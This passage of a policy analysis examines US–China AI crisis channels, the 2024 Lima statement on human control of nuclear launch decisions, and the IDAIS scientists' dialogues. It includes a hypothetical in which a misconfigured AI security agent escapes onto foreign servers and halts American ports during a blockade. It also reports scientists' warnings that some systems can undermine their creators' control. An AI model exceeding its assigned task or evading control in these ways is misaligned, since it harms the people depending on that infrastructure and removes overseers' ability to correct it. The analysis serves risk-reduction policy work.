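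One solution would be for each side to use the line only to report what its own systems were doing and how to stop them, not to accuse the other. The two governments would then not need to agree on who caused an incident before one accepted a warning from the other. The receiving government could still doubt the warning, but it would have the technical details.

The shared fear that makes the proposal workable in peacetime might not last in a war either. If an AI accident in the United States delayed American ships on their way to Taiwan, a Chinese official might well see no reason to hurry to help.

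### Placing a call on the older lines

Elmgren and Koh find four weaknesses in using the existing hotlines for AI: they are too slow, their staff lack the expertise, the two sides have no agreed procedures for AI incidents, and the lines tend to suffer whenever relations worsen. The older hotlines differ considerably in how contact begins.

The leaders' hotline is a secure telephone link between the two capitals. As with most calls between heads of government, aides normally settle on a time, find out what each president wants to discuss and line up interpreters first. The main advantage of the hotline is that both presidents have the authority to order almost any action. But they could not usefully discuss which server addresses to block, so specialists would have to follow up through another channel.

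The Defense Telephone Link connects the two countries' defence establishments. Elmgren and Koh say that a call on it requires 48 hours' notice. This gives the other side two days to decide who should speak, or whether anyone should. That delay might be acceptable for a dispute about a coming military exercise, but an AI agent could spread a long way in two days. If both governments wanted to talk sooner, they could presumably waive the notice, but neither could count on the other to agree.

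The maritime agreement provides for meetings but not a telephone line. Officers from both sides meet, usually once a year, to review encounters between ships and aircraft, and the agreement also allows special meetings. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan on 1 April 2001, the two militaries didn't hold a special meeting until September, on Guam. A meeting five months later can help prevent another collision, which is roughly the purpose of the fourth IAPS function, but any explanation of the first one comes too late to be useful.

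Godek and Elmgren propose adapting these military channels to cover AI weapons in the physical world, such as an uncrewed ship that strays into the path of a foreign ship. The two militaries could also use their planned memorandum on crisis communication to shorten the notice required for a call.

### Calls that went unanswered

Elmgren and Koh describe four cases in which politics affected the lines. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan collision in 2001. China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023.

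The four cases are less alike than this list suggests. In 1999 President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton by telephone until a week after the bombing. Other accounts of the 2001 crisis mostly describe American diplomats and commanders who could not reach Chinese officials by ordinary telephone, so the unanswered calls may not have been on the presidential line. American diplomats in Beijing were negotiating with the Foreign Ministry within days, and China released the plane's 24 crew members after eleven days.

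The cases from 2022 and 2023 concern the military line. According to Elmgren and Koh, China never formally suspended the line during the Pelosi visit, but it cancelled several other military dialogues, which made the line unusable in practice. The balloon case is the clearest refusal of the four, because both governments described it publicly at the time. The Pentagon said it had asked for a secure call between the two defence chiefs immediately after shooting the balloon down on 4 February 2023, and that China had declined. China's Defence Ministry replied that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

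Nothing in these cases suggests a broken line. If somebody cuts an undersea cable or a telephone exchange loses power, engineers can switch to a satellite link or a second route, but they cannot make the other side answer a call it has decided to ignore.

In a war, a caller might not know whether an unanswered call meant a technical fault or a refusal. Testing the line every day would help the two governments tell the difference. If the morning's test worked and nobody picked up that afternoon, the silence was probably deliberate. If the test also failed, a fault would be more likely, although a government could fake one to avoid talking. The danger is greatest when a real fault looks like a refusal, because a president who thinks the other side won't talk may conclude that it has already decided to escalate. On the Defense Telephone Link, a government can refuse a call by not agreeing on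 a time for it, so there may be no unanswered call to interpret.

China's reasons for keeping quiet are unclear. It may have been protesting, since it believed the United States had wronged it in 1999, 2001 and 2022, and it objected to the shooting down of the balloon in 2023. Chinese leaders may also dislike speaking to a foreign counterpart before they have agreed among themselves on what to say, which takes days in a sudden crisis. If slow decisions were the problem, technical staff could perhaps still use an AI line to exchange warnings about a computer fault while their leaders deliberated, because such a warning needs no political position. If China was protesting, it would probably leave a new line unanswered too.

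The United States was also the side that wanted to talk in all four cases, and none of them involved fighting. They don't show how Washington would respond to a call from Beijing after a Chinese attack, or whether China would stay silent if it had an accident of its own to explain.

### Civilian or military hosts

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the incident channel. They write that political shocks can affect any link between the two countries, but that military institutions may be especially exposed. For the United States, they suggest that the State Department lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models with the companies that make them. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and assesses models before release. The Cyberspace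 Administration might also lead alone, since the Foreign Ministry lacks technical expertise.

Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, but neither has a staff that normally deals with computer emergencies. Unless the governments hand the channel to somebody else, the first AI warning will arrive at an economics ministry.

The case for having the armed forces host the AI incident channel rests on what happens in a war. Armed forces keep command posts staffed day and night and protect their communications against attack, which a civilian regulator may have had no reason to do. The military is also the body that would have to be persuaded that an intrusion was an accident. A warning sent to a civilian agency has to reach the defence department before it can stop a retaliatory strike, and each extra office adds time. In a long war, military lines might be the only ones still staffed.

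A civilian office can also work through the night. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with other governments around the clock. Its director is a State Department official and its deputy director is a serving military officer. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI version with a deputy from CAISI. Adding a military officer to that office would address part of the objection, because the officer could call the Pentagon directly.

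A staffed line may still go unanswered. China left the military line dormant in 2022 and 2023, and no one has attributed this to a shortage of duty officers in the People's Liberation Army. Based on those years, civilian hosts look like the better choice for a crisis without fighting. The evidence is much weaker for a war, because there has never been a civilian line and the military one has not been tested in wartime.

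Civilian and military hosts also differ in what they can honestly promise. A Chinese internet regulator can say that a company's AI agent has escaped, but may not know whether the army is also running an operation against the same target. A Chinese general would know, but would have strong reasons to lie. American officials would have the same problem when warning China. A warning confirmed by both a civilian agency and the military would therefore be more credible than one from either alone.

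### A runaway agent on the third day of a blockade

A hypothetical case shows where time would be lost. One winter, Chinese ships are blockading Taiwan while American supply ships load in California for the western Pacific. A security company in Hangzhou has set an AI agent to find and repair flaws in a client's freight software. Because of a bad setting, the agent gets onto rented servers abroad and tries to repair the same software at American ports. The cranes stop, including those at the dock where the supply ships are loading.

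The timings below are guesses. They assume that the Cyberspace Administration runs the Chinese end of an incident channel, that the channel works, and that everybody in Beijing wants to send the warning.

| Beijing time | Washington time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00, day three | 13:00, day two | The agent escapes and the first cranes stop |
| 03:00 | 14:00 | An engineer in Hangzhou notices |
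| 06:00 | 17:00 | The company's managers tell the Cyberspace Administration |
| 10:00 | 21:00 | The Chinese military confirms that it did not order an attack on the ports |
| 13:00 | 00:00, day three | Chinese leaders approve a warning |
| 13:10 | 00:10 | The message reaches Washington |
| 15:10 | 02:10 | American specialists confirm that its instructions stop the agent |

The whole process takes a little over thirteen hours. Eleven hours pass before anyone sends the message, and transmission takes ten minutes. The three hours allowed for the managers in Hangzhou may be optimistic, because they would be admitting that their product had helped to paralyse American ports in wartime, which could be very dangerous for them in China as well as in the United States. The military's answer, for which four hours are allowed, could easily take a day or might never come.

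Elmgren and Koh hope that the Cyberspace Administration could pass warnings to technical counterparts without first sending them up the political chain. In this case that would save about three hours. But a mid-level official would have to contact the enemy on the third day of a blockade without asking permission, and few would risk that unless their leaders had approved it in advance and in writing.

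The message would need to list the servers the agent was using, describe what it was changing and explain how to shut it out. Chinese officials might hesitate to share this, because American hackers could learn from it where a Chinese company kept its machines. The Americans could not confirm that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but they could test the instructions. They would do so on an isolated copy of the software, because applying an enemy's instructions directly to a working port would be reckless. If the instructions worked, the cranes could start again whether or not anybody in Washington believed the rest of the message.

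The other lines would do worse. If China asked for a call on the Defense Telephone Link at 13:00, the 48 hours' notice would delay it until 13:00 on day five. The leaders' hotline could be much faster if Trump agreed to take the call, but he and Xi would almost certainly talk about the blockade and might not mention the port software at all. The maritime agreement provides for a meeting some months later.

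American analysts would have had eleven hours to examine the intrusion before the warning arrived. If they had already blamed the Chinese military, the IAPS exclusion would require the staff on the incident line to send the matter elsewhere. The warning would reach Washington at ten past midnight, so if the office running the American end opened at nine, nobody would read it for almost nine hours.

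## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions

The Lima statement is one sentence about how the United States and China should each control their own nuclear weapons. Each country can carry it out without the other's help, whereas a hotline works only if the other side answers. But a war might change what each government was willing to do.

### What the two presidents affirmed

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, about two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

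The official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, but the two sides differed in emphasis. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before and that it was an important step, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project. The account by Xinhua's Han and Yang opens with Xi's lessons from four years of relations with Biden. Xi named Taiwan first among four red lines and mentioned AI as one of several global problems that called for cooperation.

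Still, both governments put the nuclear point in writing, which they have not done for the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

The wording is cautious. "Maintain" implies that humans already control the decision, so neither president was admitting a problem or agreeing to change anything. "Affirmed the need" is also weaker than a promise never to automate a launch. The sentence comes in a paragraph about AI but doesn't mention AI itself, so it would apply equally to a simple automatic trigger that engineers could have built in the 1970s.

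### Why China hesitated

The United States, Britain and France had gone further in a 2022 paper for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States then pressed China and Russia to make a similar promise. Chhabra, the White House official who co-led the American team at Geneva, said in the summer of 2024 that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that every country should agree to that.

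China at first refused to commit to human control of nuclear decisions, according to the White House and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. In September 2024, about sixty governments at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that included the three Western powers' wording almost unchanged. China attended but did not endorse the document. Experts told GZERO Media that Beijing had signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so officially and directly.

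Beijing did not fully explain its refusal. One likely reason is that it avoids almost all nuclear negotiations. China has long argued that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). In July 2024 it had suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China also promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in the summer of 2024 it was asking the other nuclear powers to promise the same. Chinese diplomats may have seen an American offer to keep a human in charge of a possible first strike as a poor substitute for that promise.

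Secrecy may have mattered too. A promise about everything that informs a nuclear decision would raise questions about radars, satellites and the software that interprets their data, and China was still building much of its early-warning system. The sentence it accepted in Lima doesn't cover those systems, which fits the secrecy explanation, though Xi may simply have preferred to make the concession to an American president in person. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks.

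Private experts may have helped indirectly. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva talks.

### Most of a nuclear decision is outside the sentence

A leader's decision to launch comes near the end of a series of steps. Satellites and radars detect something that could be an attack, and officers use software to judge whether it is real. Advisers then give the leader a set of options, each with its own targets. If the leader decides to launch, officers check that the order is genuine and pass it to the crews who launch the missiles. The table compares how much of this process each undertaking covers. The last column uses Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding, as reported by AsiaOne.

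| Step | Lima, 2024 | United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Bessent's account of Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an attack is real | Left out | Covered where critical to the decision | Unclear |
| Drawing up options and targets | Left out | Covered where critical to the decision | Unclear |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered, as a major military action |
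| Carrying out the order | Unclear | Covered where critical | Unclear |
| Using conventional weapons | Only the general call for prudence | Left out | Covered, at least for major operations |

Suppose a warning system predicts with 97 per cent confidence that missiles will land in twelve minutes, and recommends one of three responses. The president follows the recommendation. A human has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but had no time to check the evidence and little reason to reject the recommendation.

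Human judgement has been most valuable at that earlier stage. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. If software had made that assessment, Soviet leaders might have received a high-confidence report of an attack while still having full control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

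The *Humanity Threshold Declaration*, published by the Elders, a group of former world leaders, calls for much of what the Lima statement leaves out. It asks nuclear-armed states to give leaders more time to decide, move away from launching on warning (firing before the incoming missiles land) and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems. This demands much more than the Lima statement does, because generals would have to change how their forces operate. At Lima, Biden complained to Xi about Chinese hacking of American civilian infrastructure, but the statement's sentence on nuclear decisions does not stop either country from hacking the other's command systems.

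Conventional weapons could also start a nuclear crisis without anyone breaking the Lima commitment. China's Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, and one of its main types, the DF-26, can carry either warhead. An American targeting program might misidentify a nuclear unit as conventional and recommend bombing it. Chinese leaders could then conclude that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces, though humans would make every decision that followed.

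### A commitment nobody can check

The presidents signed nothing in Lima, so the commitment exists only in the two governments' summaries of the meeting. It has no inspectors, no procedure for complaints and no later meeting to review it. A new US president could drop it without asking Congress, and Xi could drop it without announcing the change.

A treaty would not have solved the problem of verifying compliance. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but human control of a launch depends partly on software and partly on highly secret orders. Even if China let American inspectors read the code, Chinese engineers could change it the next day. And no one can tell from a missile in flight whether a person ordered the launch.

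Each government's own rules therefore matter. In October 2024, the Biden administration prohibited removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions, in rules accompanying a national security memorandum. A president can withdraw such rules, but Congress added a more durable statement that December in the annual defence act. Under the act, US policy is that the Pentagon's use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This covers carrying out the order, which the Lima statement does not clearly do, but the clause carries no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023, which would have barred federal spending on a launch by an automated system without meaningful human control, had not become law when Biden and Xi met.

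China does not appear to have published a comparable rule. Its defence white papers describe its nuclear forces as under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. In a November 2025 white paper, it restated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In principle that promise makes automation less tempting, because a country that waits to be hit before it fires has less need to decide in minutes. But the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe work on an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire once it detected incoming missiles, leaving its leaders about as little time to decide as American leaders have.

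### Neither repeated nor withdrawn since 2025

Trump and Xi have talked about both nuclear weapons and AI, but mostly as separate subjects. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump said the two had discussed nuclear arms control. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), the White House account focused mainly on economic ties, while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, emphasised a broader strategic understanding. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump in Washington that September that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. The paragraphs on AI that the two governments published afterwards do not mention nuclear weapons.

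Shenzhen offered the best opportunity to repeat the Lima sentence. Trump met Xi there on 19 November 2026, and on the same day he met Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, together. The three leaders issued a short declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, limits on international courts, and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI or human control.

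The omission may not mean much. Russia was not a party to the Lima statement, and Putin may not have wanted to join it. Trump may also have seen no reason to repeat one of Biden's last diplomatic successes. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the separate meeting between Trump and Xi, Xi's call for human control of AI did not mention weapons. Trump named "super intelligence" alongside farm goods and energy as an area for more cooperation.

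Bessent's account of the next day did not mention nuclear weapons, although an agreement on all major military actions would include their use. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Lima commitment probably still stands, mainly because neither government has renounced it. The nuclear-risk dialogue promised in Shenzhen could provide the follow-up it has lacked. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) argued that progress would need sustained talks among diplomatic, political and military experts, and that clear orders from the leaders to begin them would be a significant outcome. The leaders promised talks but set no time frame, Renshaw and Hunnicutt note. Daryl Kimball, head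 of the Arms Control Association, told them that the reaffirmation was positive but that "we need much more than rhetoric".

### How the commitment could fail in a war

The Lima statement does not depend on travel, money, legal room or trusted individuals, which are four of the six dependencies. It does not need permission in the usual sense either, because nobody has to take part in anything, but both leaders must still want to honour it. It does depend on communications. Although it needs no working line between Washington and Beijing, each leader must be able to reach his own nuclear forces, and an enemy would have reasons to attack those links.

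Open repudiation seems the least likely failure, because a government that announced it was handing its nuclear weapons to a machine would frighten its allies as well as its enemy. Chinese leaders might still want Washington to believe that retaliation would be automatic if they feared an American strike would kill them before they could order it. An automatic system deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it. Yet the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed to let a few surviving officers launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been destroyed, was kept largely secret during the Cold War.

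Leaders can also ignore a statement without withdrawing it. In January 2022 China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States issued the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (White House, 2022). Its best-known line was one about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had adopted in 1985. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher alert. He never withdrew the statement, and he and the other two leaders repeated the 1985 line in Shenzhen while the war continued. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, but the statement did not stop Putin from making nuclear threats.

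Quiet delegation is more worrying because it could happen in small steps that each seem sensible. In the second week of a war over Taiwan, for example, American strikes on Chinese radars and command posts, meant to protect ships, could also damage systems that the nuclear forces use. Officers left with one of their three sources of warning might let software combine the remaining data and report directly to the leadership. Later, as links to the missile units became unreliable, they might prepare an order that takes effect if contact is lost for a certain number of hours, and someone might suggest that a computer count the hours.

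The first step doesn't break the Lima commitment, since it concerns warning. The last step probably does, but the commitment doesn't specify when the human has to decide, so a lawyer could argue that a human made the decision by approving the order and that the computer only carried it out.

The statement also does not specify which human must be in control. A leader who feared being cut off could authorise generals or submarine captains to fire nuclear weapons on their own judgement, as President Dwight Eisenhower did for some American commanders in the 1950s. That would be dangerous, but it would satisfy the wording because a human would still be in control. For armed forces under pressure, it also seems a more natural choice than relying on new software, since commanders know their officers better. The choice is less obvious in China, where the party leadership closely guards its control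 of nuclear weapons and a leader who distrusted his generals might prefer a machine that could not disobey him.

The commitment could also fail if one side stopped trusting the other to keep it. At Lima, Xi told Biden that mutual trust would suffer if the United States kept saying one thing and doing another, according to Han and Yang. In a war, each government would lie to the other about many things, and neither could prove that it was keeping this commitment. A rumour that American submarines had received automatic launch orders might persuade Chinese planners to prepare their own. The Lima statement could then have no practical effect in either country, even if both presidents still publicly supported it.

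This could take weeks or a single afternoon, and outsiders would probably not know. A working channel would help a little, because one government could ask the other about a rumour, though it would have to decide how far to trust any denial.

### Was it an empty promise?

The obvious criticism of the Lima statement is that Biden and Xi promised not to let a machine start a nuclear war, which neither government intended to do, and did not restrict the uses of AI that their armed forces wanted, such as faster warning and targeting. Chhabra himself described human control as long-stated American policy. Chinese leaders have spent decades making sure that nobody can use a nuclear weapon without their order, and would be unlikely to give that power to a computer.

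Sullivan answered that the statement showed the two countries could manage a serious risk while competing. He also called it a first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic danger, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). China's earlier refusal supports his first point, because Beijing would have had little reason to hold out for months if it had given up nothing by agreeing. Its agreement also set a public standard. A Chinese or American officer who proposed an automatic launch system would now be contradicting his own president, and other governments can ask Russia why it has not made the same promise.

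Later events have given less support to the claim that Lima was a first step. No official AI talks followed for almost two years, and when they resumed, the governments linked them to trade and emphasized misuse by criminals and terrorists. Neither government has said that Lima made the 2026 agreements easier to reach.

The criticism is fair for peacetime, when either country can keep the promise with almost no effort. But it assumes that governments will continue not to want automatic launch, and a war that threatened to cut leaders off from their weapons is the most likely thing to change that. The promise would then be difficult to keep for the first time, and neither side could check whether the other was keeping it.

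## Scientists' contact: IDAIS, shared reports and published work

The government talks, the alert line and the Lima statement all depend on what the two presidents want. AI scientists have their own channels, from private meetings to public papers. The best known is IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which senior Chinese and Western researchers meet for a few days and sign a joint statement addressed mainly to governments. The signatories speak only for themselves, though most of the Chinese ones work for state universities or government-backed institutes.

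### Who runs IDAIS

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. All four were still involved in April 2026, when they sat in the front row for the London group photograph, published in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

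A small American non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises the meetings. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it after working on the first one with FAR.AI, an American AI safety research group, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It began as a "fiscally sponsored project" of FAR.AI, an arrangement in which an established charity receives a new group's donations and lends it legal status. FAR.AI announced the Forum's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) and said its own chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

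The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The organisers' accounts of the meetings list hosts and partners but no donors, so an outsider can't easily tell whose withdrawal would end the series. The partners have included the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, in Venice, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. In Shanghai, the partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, so the Chinese scientists haven't needed American visas to attend.

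Some contact continues between meetings. In March 2026 Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua's AI college for a seminar with Yao and other researchers. According to *Safe AI Forum*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the Forum also supervises fellows who may work on standards for reporting AI incidents, joint investigations and crisis procedures. The two governments left out these details, among others, when they announced the incident channel, though there is no sign that either has asked for the work.

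### How the scientists write a statement

In Venice, the scientists spent the first day discussing early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes and ways to verify agreements. They turned those discussions into a statement and presented it to visiting policymakers on the second day, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In Beijing and Shanghai, they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The London group produced and signed a text of more than a thousand words in three days, so the organisers had probably brought a draft.

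Two published versions of the Venice statement differ on funding for independent safety research, which suggests that people bargain over the wording. In the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, new funds for this research should eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says only "a significant fraction". Somebody probably replaced the number with the vaguer phrase after the meeting, although the order of the two versions is not certain.

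| Meeting | Date | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (at Ditchley Park) | 31 October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines: no AI that can copy or improve itself unaided, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety before release, and independent research on verification |
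| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing, red lines that states can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Joint work to keep AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons from non-state groups |

The later statements include evidence that developers had already approached or crossed the Beijing red lines. In Shanghai the scientists wrote that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and sometimes did. In London they wrote that leading systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Neither government had banned the development of such systems. The London statement asked for testing before release, delays where needed and checks on who could use the most capable models, but did not repeat the demand for a ban.

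The London statement is also the easiest for the two governments to accept, because it concerns threats from criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. It gives the United States and China "a particular responsibility for coordination".

### Two languages, two definitions

The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ slightly. Both appear in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which labels the English as the original and the Chinese as the official translation.

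The most important difference is in a footnote defining non-state actors. The English version includes individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. If a ministry hired a private company to break into foreign networks, the English definition could cover the company because it is non-governmental, but the Chinese definition would not, because the ministry authorised the work. The United States has charged employees of Chinese hacking contractors in recent years, so the two governments could easily argue over such a case.

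The Chinese translation also changes what is at stake from trillions of dollars and millions of lives to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a slip, perhaps because Chinese uses units of ten thousand and a hundred million for large numbers. It does no harm in an appeal to governments, but a similar slip in an emergency warning could mislead the people deciding how to respond.

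### Who signs, and who must ask first

On the lists IDAIS published, signatories from mainland China made up about half of the names in Beijing and Shanghai, over a third in Venice and about a fifth at Oxford. The organisers may have invited more Chinese scientists to the meetings in China, but it is also easier for them to attend without travelling abroad.

Of the 15 mainland signatories in Shanghai, 11 worked for state universities or government-backed institutes. Seven were at Tsinghua or Fudan University, two at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The other four were Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the heads or founders of two companies and a consultancy.

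University staff generally need their employer's approval to travel. It is unclear whether they also need it to sign a statement, but a cautious professor would probably ask. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which the laboratory co-hosted. Zhou is not listed as a signatory, although two of the laboratory's researchers are. Zhou may have been too busy to review the text, or the head of a state laboratory may have less freedom to sign than its researchers.

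American rules may already have affected who attends IDAIS meetings. In early 2025 the US government put the AI company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. Senior people from both had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, but nobody from either signed the Shanghai statement. An American charity has reason to be careful about inviting people from listed organizations, though a listing doesn't forbid conversation and guest lists change for many reasons.

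IDAIS relies on a few people whom both sides know. Only seven people signed all of the first four statements: the four founders, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. Yao is nearly 80. Tsinghua could appoint another senior scientist in his place, but that person might need years to earn the same trust from Americans and the same attention from Chinese officials.

### Looking for an effect on policy

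There is no public evidence that an IDAIS statement has changed a law, a negotiating position or an official agreement in either country. The organisers report that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing red lines, but this does not show that the officials intended to adopt them.

Two of the scientists' statements came before similar government moves, but the timing doesn't show influence. The Venice statement called for governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and report incidents, and two years later the United States and China agreed to set up the incident channel. The London statement focused on non-state groups about a month before Bessent described the same concern as the purpose of the new government talks. However, Anthropic had just revealed how well Mythos could hack, which gave scientists and finance ministers the same reason to worry at the same time.

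China's official interest in AI risk also predates the IDAIS meetings. In an October 2023 initiative, its Foreign Ministry called for using technology to prevent AI risks and supported discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China published the initiative about two weeks before the first IDAIS meeting. The day after that meeting, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but diplomats would have settled most of its text by then.

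China set up a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025, and several of the organisations behind it send people to IDAIS. IDAIS's Venice statement had urged states to support such institutes, but China already had models to copy, since Britain and the United States had announced theirs in 2023.

In Venice the scientists called on states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". The two governments did the opposite in 2026, when they made their AI dialogue part of trade negotiations.

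The scientists could still have influenced people in ways that leave no public record. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who has signed three IDAIS statements, advises the Chinese government on AI. In 2026 Xue also took part in a discussion of AI risk with the American senator Bernie Sanders, which Tsinghua University described as showing "a rare alignment" between Chinese and American scholars. Outsiders would not know if Xue had privately tried to persuade a minister to take loss of control seriously, or whether the attempt had worked.

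### The Pugwash comparison

IDAIS's supporters often compare it to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The Beijing statement says that scientific and governmental coordination helped avert nuclear catastrophe during that period. Gardels makes the comparison explicitly and credits Pugwash with influencing the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, among others. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

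Gardels edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge. Pugwash's influence is also hard to separate from that of the governments' own scientific advisers, some of whom attended. But at least one Pugwash idea reached the leaders. In September 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect secret underground tests, and Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December. The treaty they agreed the next year left out underground tests, so it did not need the stations. Still, historians can trace the proposal from a scientists' meeting to a head of government, which nobody has yet been able to do for anything in an IDAIS statement.

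The age difference partly explains this. Pugwash was five years old in 1962, while IDAIS was only three in 2026, and most official records of the period were still closed. Soviet scientists also needed the Communist Party's approval to attend Pugwash, but their meetings were still useful. Party approval may even have helped, because the Americans could assume that the Soviet delegation would report back to Moscow on the ideas it discussed. Chinese participants in IDAIS may be useful to American officials for the same reason.

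A bigger difference is that many of the physicists at early Pugwash meetings had worked on nuclear weapons or advised governments about them, while most IDAIS signatories are academics who may not know what the most capable AI models can do. Those models belong to companies, which often keep them unreleased for months. Gardels sees the scientists' distance from commercial interests as a source of moral authority, and that may be right for a public appeal. An engineer at the company that built a specific model would be much more useful for a warning about it. A few company researchers have signed, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun.

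The Pugwash record is a limited guide to a war over Taiwan, because the United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other. The closest case is probably Vietnam. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who attended Pugwash meetings, sent messages to North Vietnam through a French scientist from the group and one of the scientist's friends. The messages arrived but did not lead to peace talks. Both messengers were French, so neither side had to send its own citizens to the other's capital. A Canadian or Singaporean member of the IDAIS circle might be able to do something similar if both governments wanted one to.

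### Reports that need no bilateral meeting

Chinese and American scientists also work together in larger international groups, which don't require their governments to agree to meet. The main product is an annual review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks, which governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for and Bengio chairs. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, and several Americans helped write the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

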